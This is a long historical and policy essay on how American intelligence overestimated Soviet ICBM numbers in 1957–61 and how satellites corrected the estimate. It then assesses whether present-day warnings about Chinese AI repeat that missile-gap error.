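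On 29 January, two Senate panels chaired by Lyndon Johnson questioned Dulles about the change. Johnson asked why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat was different. Dulles replied that the new figures also reflected further evidence the CIA had gathered about Soviet decisions. He told the senators that 15 of the 21 successful long-range test firings were in 1959, and that for planning purposes the Soviet Union had about ten operational ICBMs. Edwin Weisl, the panels' special counsel, cross-examined him until after half past five. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest missile-gap hearing on record.

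Johnson's question was fair, because much of the apparent fall in the estimate came from a change of unit. In 1958 the agencies had allowed for 500 missiles in inventory in 1962. The main figure for mid-1962 was now 250 to 350, but that counted only missiles on launchers. The comparable inventory figure was 325 to 450. Some senators suspected that the administration had found a way to make an alarming number look smaller, but even 250 to 350 was far too high.

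The agencies also had not learned what Soviet leaders intended. They had inferred it partly by calculating how many missiles the Soviet Union would need. To destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated America's nuclear bombers, and other targets not protected against blast, it would need 225 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 if they performed as well as the evidence allowed, and 470 if they performed as badly as it allowed. Adding protected missile sites and naval bases raised the requirement to between 480 and 1,340. In the State Department's text of a companion estimate, the agencies describe their figures for Soviet missile reliability as "working assumptions only".

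The estimators rejected 480 as a Soviet goal because it would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on a more modest force. By August they had stopped relying on the calculation, writing that its results were "too various to provide a reliable basis" for estimating what the Soviet Union wanted.

The agencies also assumed that Soviet planners wanted to be able to strike American forces first. According to Naftali, Soviet records show that the planners were not seeking that ability and feared an American attack. Switching from estimating Soviet capabilities to estimating Soviet intentions was reasonable in principle, but the agencies had even less evidence about intentions.

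Dulles was angry about the hearing and ordered a stronger effort. In April 1960 the CIA set up a task force of about 30 analysts under Proctor, with Inlow as deputy. Six months later Proctor reported that it had made no major breakthrough and could not foresee one.

### The services and their budgets

Until the early 1960s, government directives left military intelligence largely to the armed services and limited the CIA mainly to economic and scientific subjects. The Air Force therefore played a leading part in estimating the threat that justified its own bombers and missiles. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to gain most from them. SAC's intelligence officers went further than Air Force headquarters, giving briefings with charts and photographs meant to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

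The Army and Navy had the same evidence as the Air Force, but their interests favored a low estimate. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 50 missiles in mid-1961. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took this estimate seriously. Most assumed that it was motivated by budgets, and naval intelligence already had a reputation for underrating Soviet nuclear work.

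The timing of the Army and Navy dissent suggests that self-interest only partly explains it. In February the two services had accepted the agreed range of 140 to 200, saying only that the truth was probably towards the low end, although their budgets gave them just as much reason to argue for a small number then. Between February and August the agencies re-examined the suspected launch sites and production plants and confirmed no operational site beyond the test range. The Army and Navy lowered their estimate to 50, while the Air Force raised its estimate slightly, from 185 to 200.

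The Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote, which the State Department has published, that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His argument was right, whatever the Army's reasons for accepting it. By June 1961 the Army and Navy estimated that only "a few" missiles were operational, while the Air Force insisted that at least 120 were.

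Budgets are a harder explanation to apply to the CIA's estimate, because the agency had no missiles or bombers to buy. Yet its figure of 150 in the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army's. Kaplan attributes this to CIA analysts sharing the general belief that the Soviet Union was building a force to attack the United States. A dozen missiles would not be enough for such an attack, so accepting that low a number seemed to them to require a different theory of what Soviet leaders wanted.

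British analysts provide a second comparison. They worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same, but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, so the intelligence alone does not explain the American figures. The British started from different assumptions about what the Soviet Union was likely to do. For most of the same period, however, they did relatively poorly on Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Britain, so they were not better analysts in general. Their accuracy on ICBMs may also reflect different interests, since no British service was trying to buy an ICBM force.

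### Leaks and the 1960 campaign

In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the hearings on the bomber gap, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier, a former aide to Symington, was now an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. The two men presented their case to Dulles on 6 August. Lanphier argued that the Soviet Union must have run more than six tests if it was going to have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable.

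An Air Force colonel who chaired the agencies' joint missile committee looked into the claim and found nothing to support it. The committee thought Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same radar in Turkey could detect. Lanphier's reasoning was sound, but it also allowed the conclusion that there had been few tests and the projection was wrong. Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that conclusion over the following months.

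Symington was not persuaded. At the end of August he told Eisenhower that his figures came from "independent sources", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. He warned in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that between 1960 and 1962 the United States might have only a slight chance of retaliating effectively to an attack. Eisenhower answered that the senator's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew. He meant the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, which he would not mention to anyone in Congress. He had also asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt that there was a missile gap.

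Democrats in the Senate mostly heard the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies disagreed. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were in a similar position after 1958, when the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, and believed they were being cautious because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

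The leaks probably distorted outsiders' beliefs about the estimates more than the estimates themselves. Parkinson and Potter say that the hostile Senate hearing influenced the next several estimates, but the CIA's own figure for mid-1961 did not rise after the hearing. The leaks' clearest effect was on public debate, where critics of the administration could cite the highest projection as though it were the agreed one.

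John Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said, and he blamed complacency and budget cuts. At other times he avoided dates and numbers, arguing that the country could not be certain of its security and that he wanted to "err on the side of security". That argument did not depend on any particular estimate, so a better estimate could not easily have refuted it. After he took office, a secret recording captured his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, blaming the "myth" of the gap on patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he had been one of those who spread it.

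## How the missile gap was disproved

By the spring of 1960, American intelligence had spent more than two years looking for Soviet ICBM bases and had confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. Bird and Bird observe that nobody at the time recognised that the task was to show that there were hardly any missiles, rather than to find them. Although one photograph can prove that a launch site exists, analysts can rule out others only by looking everywhere one could be.

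Air Force officers argued that missiles might be hidden in medieval towers, and they relied on nobody being able to show from a picture that a tower was empty. Fred Kaplan gave the best reply on the panel at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum. He said that a missile in a tower would still need a command post and a supply line, and the pictures showed nothing around the tower.

### What the U-2 could cover

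*Why Gambit and Hexagon?* (Schultz, 2012) reports that a U-2 pilot first photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam on 5 August 1957, after following railway lines across Kazakhstan. A second U-2 flew directly over the range on 28 August, two days after TASS announced the missile test. These pictures showed analysts what to look for, because Soviet launch sites in the field turned out to resemble those at the test ranges.

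The U-2 was much less useful for showing that there were no other sites. It made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union in four years, and each one risked a diplomatic protest. Eisenhower ordered the sixteen-month halt because of the protests and hopes for an arms control agreement.

The last flight, on 1 May 1960, might have shortened the controversy by a year if its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had not been shot down on his way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that his pictures would have shown launch facilities at both. Analysts could also have matched Yur'ya with a new launch complex at Tyuratam and realised that a second type of ICBM was coming. Even without the shootdown, the planners had little time to try again, because, as Schultz notes, the angle of the sun allowed photography of these sites only between May and July.

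### The review of suspected sites

Meanwhile, the agencies were re-examining the evidence they already had. The Air Force kept a long list of suspected launch sites and had briefed the other agencies on its conclusions without giving the joint missile committee the data behind them. The committee's chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland, had to demand the data from the Air Force, his own service.

Apart from Tyuratam, the working group found no probable sites when it reviewed about 95 suspected ones in April 1960. The four "possible" sites were Plesetsk, Polyarnyy Ural, Ust'-Ukhta and Kapustin Yar, an older test range for shorter-range missiles. A permanent group then repeated the work in more detail. Its member from the National Security Agency recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that an Air Force major chaired the group, and that it met almost daily and reviewed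 about six sites a day. In this analyst's judgement, the members managed to put aside their agencies' positions.

The review could remove places from the list, but it could not rule out regions that no camera had covered. Inlow argued that 500 missiles might need half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of such a workforce anywhere. His argument therefore did not depend on photographing every region. It was strong against 500 missiles but much weaker against five or fifty, since a small programme might well escape notice.

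### CORONA

To settle that, the United States needed a camera that could cover most of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had approved a satellite for this, called CORONA, on 7 February 1958. It took photographs on film and dropped the film to earth in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The government told the public that the launches belonged to a programme called Discoverer.

*CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which operated the satellites, counts twelve failed missions before anything came back. Richard Bissell, who managed the programme for the CIA, called it "a most heartbreaking business". After an aircraft failure, engineers could question the pilot or examine the machine, but after a satellite failure they had to guess the cause from radio data alone, and they learned that a guess was wrong when the next satellite failed too.

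The thirteenth mission succeeded but carried no film. The fourteenth was launched on 18 August 1960 and the next day returned film covering more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The CIA (1995) puts the area photographed at a million square miles, including parts of Eastern Europe, while the NRO puts it at 1.65 million. Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of the Soviet Union's area. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence about ICBM deployment.

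The first satellite cameras could distinguish only objects about 40 feet across or larger. Their pictures were far coarser than the U-2's but good enough to show a large clearing with roads and launch pads. Only 12 of the first 30 missions, from 1960 to 1962, were productive. The first usable picture of an ICBM site came from a mission launched on 10 December 1960. The site was apparently Plesetsk, the subject of the CIA's first report based on satellite film. Even with the photograph, analysts did not firmly identify the site as an SS-6 complex until 1962.

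### New missiles and Colonel Penkovsky

The agencies had expected a large SS-6 force in large part because they had seen no sign of a successor, but evidence of one emerged while CORONA was starting work. On 24 October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, was among the dead, and Moscow Radio said that he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and then three months without tests. They gradually worked out that the missile had been a new type on its first trial. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed the existence of the SS-7, and one in April revealed the SS-8. With two better missiles coming, Soviet planners had a good reason to build very few launchers for the SS-6.

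A spy told the CIA much the same thing. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM force when there was practically none. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles eventually, because it could direct its whole economy to building them.

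In May 1961 Penkovsky's claim was unverified, and he gave an impression of the force rather than a count. He later supplied about 5,000 pages of Soviet documents. The CIA was already reviewing its figures and might revise them, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, written eight days before his report. The agencies' June estimate, issued three weeks after the report, still gave an agreed range starting at 50 launchers. Penkovsky's information seems to have made it easier to believe that the force was small, but not to have proved it. After his report, Inlow realised that the evidence for a large force "really hadn't been much".

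### The estimates of June and September 1961

In June the agencies acknowledged that they might have failed to confirm more sites either because Soviet security and gaps in coverage were hiding them or because the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles. Satellite pictures taken in June and July showed two ICBM complexes. Early in September the Hyland panel met again and concluded that there were no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers.

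| | August 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, or agreed estimate | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |

*American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961. The August 1960 and June 1961 figures are for the middle of the year. The September figures are for that month, except the Air Force's, which is for mid-1961.*

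Even then, the agencies did not have complete coverage. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely. That was enough to rule out a large force, so the agencies had grounds to cut their estimate as much as they did.

If missile complexes were scattered at random and analysts could see half of the likely area, one complex would have an even chance of being out of sight, and the chance of ten all being out of sight would be about one in a thousand. The agencies expected the new sites to have eight launchers per complex, so the Air Force's June figure of 120 launchers would mean 15 complexes, and analysts should have seen seven or eight of them. They had five confirmed or possible complexes in all, some still under construction for the new missiles.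 Two of the five, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places analysts had not previously suspected. The odds are only a rough guide, because real planners do not scatter sites at random.

The same evidence also showed that analysts could find Soviet missile sites in photographs. In the western Soviet Union, they identified about 50 fixed sites, with about 200 pads, for medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, although they had expected these missiles to be in mobile units. They kept their estimate of 250 to 300 operational medium-range launchers and held it with more confidence. If Soviet crews had been good at hiding launch sites, or analysts bad at recognising them, the medium-range sites should have been missing from the photographs too.

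### Four launchers, or 10 to 25

The September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Popular accounts sometimes give the figure as four missiles, but that number comes from the CIA's later reconstruction of the programme. John Prados said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum that four never appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate as the current Soviet strength.

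The two figures also cover slightly different things. The four launchers counted later were all at one operational complex. The September range was for launchers that could fire at the United States. Its lower end included some at the Tyuratam test range, and its upper end allowed for a few complexes that the satellites might have missed. As a count of operational launchers, the September estimate was still between two and a half and six times too high, but the error was at most 21 launchers, compared with at least 136 in the February 1960 projection.

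### Why the Air Force held out

The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented in September. He estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. He argued that the SS-6 had been ready early and had performed well in tests, so Soviet leaders must have deployed it in substantial numbers and would keep deploying it until its successors were ready.

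Most of the agencies had reasoned the same way a year earlier, and nobody could prove him wrong while nearly half of the likely area was still poorly covered. But his argument had become harder to defend, because it now held only if the Soviet Union had built dozens of launchers for a cumbersome missile, mostly in places the satellites had missed, while preparing simpler sites for better missiles.

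The Air Force also had a lot to lose. It was asking for several thousand Minuteman missiles, a new American ICBM, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). Gilpatric, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought the Air Force feared falling behind the Navy and its missile submarines. This may explain why the Air Force was the last to lower its estimate of Soviet missiles. Even so, it cut the estimate by more than half between June and September, which it had no budgetary reason to do.

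### Making the correction public

Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for years but could not tell Congress about the U-2, so senators who had seen leaked Air Force figures concluded that he was either lying or badly informed. The Soviet Union exposed the U-2 when it shot down Powers, but the plane's pictures were incomplete, and releasing them would not have settled the argument. CORONA was still secret and had produced only one usable picture of an ICBM site by the time he left office. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said that the missile gap "shows every sign" of being a fiction like the bomber gap (quoted in Weapons and Warfare), but he could offer no evidence.

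The new administration soon reached the same view. Gilpatric recalled in a WGBH interview that by February or March he and McNamara had decided that any gap favoured the United States, whether measured by number of missiles, explosive power or reliability. The official estimate still projected a large Soviet force, so they seem to have stopped believing it before the agencies withdrew it. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the opposite claim. The news leaked again after the September estimate. Within four days the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, wrote that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

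Gilpatric made the correction official on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy read the speech in advance, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes to it. The administration wanted to warn the Soviet Union, which was challenging Western access to Berlin, and to persuade America's European allies to build up their conventional forces.

In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric gave figures for American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but none for Soviet missiles. He said that after a surprise attack the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. This answered the fear behind the missile gap, that Soviet missiles could disarm the United States. He only hinted at how he knew. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*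 quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts. The public had to take his word for it, and the government did not acknowledge its spy satellites until 1978.

Khrushchev learned from the speech that the Americans knew how few missiles he had. Timothy Naftali argues that this pushed him into more aggressive moves in 1962, ending in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no record of anyone suggesting that he use it to convey this.

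### What made the correction possible

Launch sites were large, fixed and slow to build. Even the top of the September estimate's range for 1963 assumed that the Soviet Union would shorten construction to about 18 months per site. Analysts who missed a site on one satellite pass could therefore find it on a later one, before it was ready to fire. Slow construction also helped with projections, because pictures from 1961 showed much of what could be operational in 1963. The agencies declined to give a figure for any later date.

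Analysts also needed photographs of places they didn't already suspect. U-2 planners had to choose targets in advance, so analysts mostly used the pictures to check existing suspicions. A satellite photographed whatever lay under its path, so analysts could find sites that nobody had thought to target.

The photographs could resolve the dispute only because the agencies had agreed on what to count. Their main measure since 1959 had been launchers, which are visible from above. CORONA would have helped much less if the agencies had still been arguing about missiles in inventory, as they were in 1957, because its photographs could not show what was inside factories and storage buildings. Even in September 1961, the agencies could say only that each launcher probably had enough missiles to fire again some hours later. Schultz adds that CORONA photographs could be used to count missile sites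 but did not reveal much about the weapons themselves. The United States built satellites with sharper cameras for that purpose, and the first flew in 1963.

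## The view that warnings about Chinese AI repeat the missile gap

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, has warned Americans against making a "bomber-missile gap" error about Chinese AI. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told senators that he was the only senior officer to have set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into use, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. He was still disputing the idea of an "AI arms race" in July 2025, according to CNAS's listing for an interview he gave, *Scaling Laws* (2025).

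The argument behind the comparison is roughly that people should discount new claims about Chinese AI because they come largely from people who gain if others believe them, the evidence can be read in several ways, and earlier claims that China would dominate AI proved inflated. The writers who draw the comparison rely on different parts of this argument, and some are making a different one.

### Versions of the comparison

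*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, describes two "mistaken sprints", in which American experts rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly thought a rival was doing the same. One was the ICBM programme of the late 1950s. The other was the atomic bomb, which many scientists worked on because they feared a Nazi bomb, although Hitler decided against a crash effort in June 1942. The article also calls some warnings about an "AI gap" with China frothy.

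For the missile gap, the article relies on Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who wrote that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. But the September 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, so the American advantage visible to the agencies was between 1.6 and 4 to one, not ten to one. The United States was ahead on either count, so the error does little to weaken the article's point.

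Christopher Mouton's commentary for RAND takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, American leaders discuss surviving a nuclear war in mine shafts, and start worrying that the Soviets might have better ones before anyone has asked whether the plan would work. Mouton's list of modern gaps includes a "cobalt gap" and an "agility gap". He complains that people don't work out which shortfalls matter, and this complaint could apply even to a perfectly measured AI gap.

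In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, disputes the narrower claim that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Many in Washington believe the claim, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling it a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning: a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

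The evidence for this comes from Chinese policy. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a large state AGI programme would need to do.

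This claim is about China's intentions, and here the parallel with the missile gap is close. American analysts assumed that because Soviet leaders could build a large missile force, they would. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging, since the analysts attributed their own country's preferences to the Soviet Union. The point about compute also resembles Roland Inlow's argument that 500 Soviet missiles would have required enough construction workers to be visible.

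But Inlow's argument was stronger, because only a government could have deployed Soviet missiles. The American effort to build AGI is private, and Chinese companies could attempt the same without the state pooling compute for them. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They have much less money for it than American companies do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese documents are good evidence that Beijing is not running a Manhattan Project for AI, but they do little to show that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

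### Who gains from the warnings

Since at least 2018, American technology companies have cited China to argue for what they wanted. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He said that if the law restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders. The commission asked for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion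 in 2024.

Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, is the clearest example of a supplier making the argument. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page led to a letter warning of China's surging capabilities and giving a five-point plan for winning.

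Other companies have cited China mainly to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China, and its head has said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote a trade association leader who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China".

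OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal. One proposal was to relax copyright limits on training data, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives copyright as an example of a rule that AI companies oppose by citing the race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often linked free development of AI with American values and that several senators then repeated the link. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

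So the first premise is largely right. Companies with contracts to win or rules to avoid have repeatedly given these warnings, much as Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the firm that built the Atlas, warned of a missile gap in 1958. It is harder to say how far their interests explain their beliefs, and a self-serving warning can still be true. POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter critical of Pentagon spending, says the Soviet threat was real but "turbocharged" by people with a stake in magnifying it, and makes the same complaint about warnings of China today.

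A speaker's interest in warning about Chinese AI is a good reason to ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but it is no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that China is about to catch up, and that a lobbyist would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the lobbyist say so should then raise that person's estimate from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

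The companies involved also have different interests. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese AI, calls the company's position a dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, so he is criticizing a sincere belief more than a sales pitch.

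Firms can also gain from overstating the American lead, because a company that sells AI models wants customers and investors to think its models are the best in the world. Politicians in office have a similar reason to overstate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying both "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "we are leading China, and all others". In 1960 the administration denied the gap that its opponents asserted, whereas today the same president can cite the race to justify a policy and then cite the American lead to claim that it works.

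The people involved also do not divide neatly into two camps, and their employers and funders are often a poor guide to their views. Schmidt now chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that warns about Chinese technology, and *Offset X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) lists Shanahan among the think tank's senior advisers. Transformer names RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of holding back Chinese AI. But RAND also published the mine shaft commentary, and Helen Toner, one of the best-known sceptics, works at CSET. Transformer's main funder also funded both organisations.

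### Evidence with more than one reading

Outsiders have to interpret much of the evidence about Chinese AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither the two governments nor the companies have a reason to disclose their progress or constraints. Rendall and colleagues add that AI cannot easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles.

Even public statements can be read in opposite ways. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Liu Guozhi, a Chinese general, has called military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. An American reader could reasonably take this as a plan to pull ahead or as an admission that China's armed forces are behind.

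Sceptics of the American warnings disagree about whether China is good at putting AI to use. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is weak at spreading AI through its economy, partly because its firms were slow to adopt earlier information technologies. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI widely suits China's strengths, such as its industrial base and its data from particular sectors.

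Ambiguous evidence is not enough to support the missile-gap comparison, though, because it can hide strength as easily as weakness. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, says that China has models it does not release, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites an argument by the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily. This worry is reasonable for secret military systems but much less so for open-weight models, which anyone can test.

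American agencies in the 1950s overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces because they filled gaps in their evidence with a shared assumption about Soviet aims. Sceptics would have to show that Americans now make assumptions about China that err in the same direction. They have a decent case on AGI, where officials seem to have assumed that Beijing wants what Silicon Valley wants. But for several years, the common assumption that Chinese developers mostly followed American research led people to underestimate how good Chinese models were.

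### How past forecasts turned out

If warnings about Chinese AI are usually inflated, old ones should look bad by now. Few of them are precise enough to check.

| Year | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman: China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No public sign of one |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg: restrictions would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Conditional, and with no date |
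| 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan: the US has "no fighting chance" in 15 years unless it wakes up | Not due until 2036 |
| 2023 | Helen Toner: fears that regulation would let China overtake are overblown | China has not overtaken, but the lag is much shorter |
| 2024 | Opponents of SB 1047: the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | California's governor vetoed the bill |

*Past claims about Chinese leadership in AI, including one by a sceptic.*

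Altman's claim was the least accurate. He made it to American intelligence officials while asking for billions of dollars in government funding, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Wang's figure for Chinese spending also looks doubtful if he meant total spending, given how much more American companies have invested, but he may have meant only government spending.

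Chaillan, who had been the Pentagon's software chief, is a less clear case. After the Financial Times reported his views, he wrote that he had never said the United States had already lost, according to The Next Web (2021). He had made a conditional forecast for 2036. If China is behind then, he can answer that the United States woke up. The warning about SB 1047 can be defended in the same way, because the bill never took effect.

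Historians know that the missile gap estimates were wrong by a factor of 35 to 50 because the agencies specified how many launchers there would be and by what date. Most warnings about Chinese AI give no such figure or date. That is a reason to give them little weight, but it also means that sceptics cannot point to a record of failure like the one from the Cold War. Critics of the idea of an AI race also collected several of these examples, so the list is not a fair sample.

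The sceptics' record is also mixed. CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* summarises a Foreign Affairs article in which Toner argued that Chinese AI lagged behind American AI and that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research. The Bulletin had offered similar reassurance a year earlier, citing American and allied dominance in chips, influential research and talent. Both were right that China was not about to take the lead. By late 2026 the best American model was still ahead of the best Chinese open-weight one.

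However, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 would have badly surprised anyone who took these articles to mean that the lag would stay long. JPMorganChase says R1 revealed a far narrower gap than people had supposed, and an essay in American Affairs treats it as a case of Chinese AI catching America by surprise. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the lag fell from 12 to 14 months to two or three. Other measures give a longer lag, but several years of evidence do not support a rule that claims of Chinese progress are always overstated.

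### Falling behind and losing a lead

An obvious objection to the comparison is that believers in the missile gap thought the United States was behind or soon would be, whereas most people who warn about Chinese AI say the United States is ahead but its lead is shrinking. Wang's letter warned of a risk of falling behind, and Vice President J. D. Vance has said that if America pauses over safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

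This difference is smaller than it looks, because the missile gap was mostly a projection too. The bomber gap is an even closer match, since the Air Force counted existing Bisons fairly accurately but overestimated future production. AI analysts can likewise measure the present lag between released models, but they have to guess how fast each side will improve. An analyst who saw the lag fall from a year to three months could extrapolate the trend and predict that China would lead within a few more months, roughly as the Air Force extrapolated from ten aircraft to 247.

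Some critics reject the race because they doubt that either country can hold a lasting lead, an argument that fits poorly with the missile-gap comparison. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for any lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had mastered the method four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but think it cannot justify skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis. The Asia Society similarly points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Stanford FSI's *The Myth of the AI Race* also says that neither country can achieve true dominance.

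The missile gap was a false alarm because the Soviet Union was much weaker than Americans feared. Arbel and Tokson's argument works only if the rival country is strong enough to copy each advance within months. A critic can argue that China is weak, or that it catches up too fast for racing to be worthwhile, but evidence for one claim counts against the other. The results since R1 fit the second claim better.

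### Which warnings to discount

The Cold War record gives little reason to discount a lag that testers have measured on models they could run themselves. Such measurements have faults, but different ones from the missile gap estimates, which analysts made without having seen the launchers. The record gives more reason to discount forecasts of where China will be in several years, though those could be wrong in either direction.

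Claims that a particular American rule will give China the lead, like the one Andreessen Horowitz made about SB 1047, deserve the most skepticism. The people who make them usually gain if the rule fails. These claims also combine a projection of Chinese progress with a guess about how much the rule would slow American companies, and they rarely include a date. Even an accurate estimate of the current gap would not show that such a claim was true.

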